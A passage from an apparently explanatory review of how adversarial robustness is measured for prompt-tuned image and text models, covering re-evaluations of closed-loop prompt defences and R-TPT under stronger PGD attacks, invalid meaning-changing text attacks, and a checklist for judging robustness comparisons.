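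| Training data | Test dataset | FAP, PGD | Closed loop, PGD | Closed loop, gradients averaged over 4 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | DTD | 16.5% | 39.0% | 28.7% |
| ImageNet | Caltech101 | 66.1% | 86.9% | 73.1% |
| 16 images per class | DTD | 31.3% | 57.6% | 19.3% |
| 16 images per class | Caltech101 | 67.3% | 92.0% | 60.4% |

With 16 images per class, the closed-loop prompts lose their advantage under the better attack and score below FAP on both datasets. The ImageNet-trained version stays ahead, but by 7 and 12 points instead of about 21 and 22.

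Averaging explains only a little of the drop in the few-shot rows. With a single draw per step, and the same budget and 100 steps as the main test, the attack already cut accuracy on DTD to 22.9%. The main attack must have been weaker in some other way, which the paper doesn't explain.

Restarting PGD eight times cut accuracy on the pets dataset from 85.2% to 54.9%, although Mądry and colleagues' tests suggested that restarts would make little difference.

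Much of the measured robustness doesn't seem to come from the loop. When Liu and colleagues removed both networks and the fixed class descriptions that start the loop, the few-shot model still kept 84.5% on Caltech101. The random views are the likeliest reason. The paper's stability theorem doesn't help either. It bounds the change in the final image vector by

$$\frac{L_x}{1-q}\,\|\delta\|,$$

where $L_x$ measures how strongly the prompted encoder amplifies a change in the image and $q$, between 0 and 1, how strongly the loop does. The bound is never smaller than $L_x\|\delta\|$, so it promises no more stability than the encoder has without the loop.

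No one has tested the 58.4% ImageNet result this way, so it is not yet good evidence that prompts can be more than twice as robust as earlier work suggested. The comparison with counterattacks is also unequal, because the scores listed for counterattacks match those in the original paper, where the attacker didn't know the defence.

The same experiment is the closest these studies come to re-evaluating an earlier test-time defence. R-TPT, a 2025 method that also tunes prompts on random views, kept 45.8% accuracy on Caltech101 and 12.8% on DTD without task-specific training when the attack used averaged gradients. In another of the paper's tests, which used a different attack and four times the budget, it kept 82.0% and 32.8%.

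### Text attacks that change the meaning

Text attacks can fail in the opposite direction and make a model look *less* robust than it is. If an attack replaces "good" with "bad" in a film review, the model should change its answer, but the change still counts as a successful attack.

*Adversarial GLUE* (2021) reports that around 90% of the examples from existing attack algorithms either changed the original meaning or misled human annotators as well. The AdvGLUE test set therefore contains only examples that passed filtering and human checks. Han and colleagues and Turbal and colleagues report success rates from automatic attacks without such a check.

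Raman and colleagues ran a user study on TextFooler-altered BoolQ passages that had fooled their adversarially trained template model. Participants answered 74% of the altered examples correctly, compared with 85% of the originals, and their average confidence fell from 90% to 75%. Participants suspected tampering in 29% of the altered examples and 6% of the originals. Raman and colleagues conclude that the model is more robust than its raw score suggests.

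Invalid examples can distort comparisons between tuning methods if they affect some methods more than others, and there is reason to expect that they do. An attack has to replace more words before a more robust model changes its prediction, which makes a change of meaning more likely. Suppose attacks succeed on 50 of 100 sentences for model A and 45 for model B, but 25 of A's successes and 10 of B's are invalid. B has the lower raw success rate, but it has 35 genuine failures to A's 25.

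The user study can't show how large this effect is because it covers only examples made against one model. A proper comparison would require people to check a sample of the successful attacks on each model. A fixed, filtered test set such as AdvGLUE avoids the problem but can't measure worst-case robustness.

### A checklist for reading a comparison

1. Does the attack go through everything that runs at test time, including prompts, adapters, random views and any adaptation?
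2. Do more steps, restarts and a larger budget lower accuracy, and does it approach zero when the budget is very large?
3. Has anyone tried an attack without gradients, with thousands of queries rather than ten?
4. If the defence is random, does the attack average its gradients over several draws?
5. Do the methods share a backbone, an output layer, training data and a budget, and did each get its own learning rate?
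6. Did the researchers run the baselines themselves, or copy scores from a paper with a different attacker?
7. Is robust accuracy clearly above guessing, and does the paper also give clean accuracy?
8. For text, did people check the successful attacks on every model?
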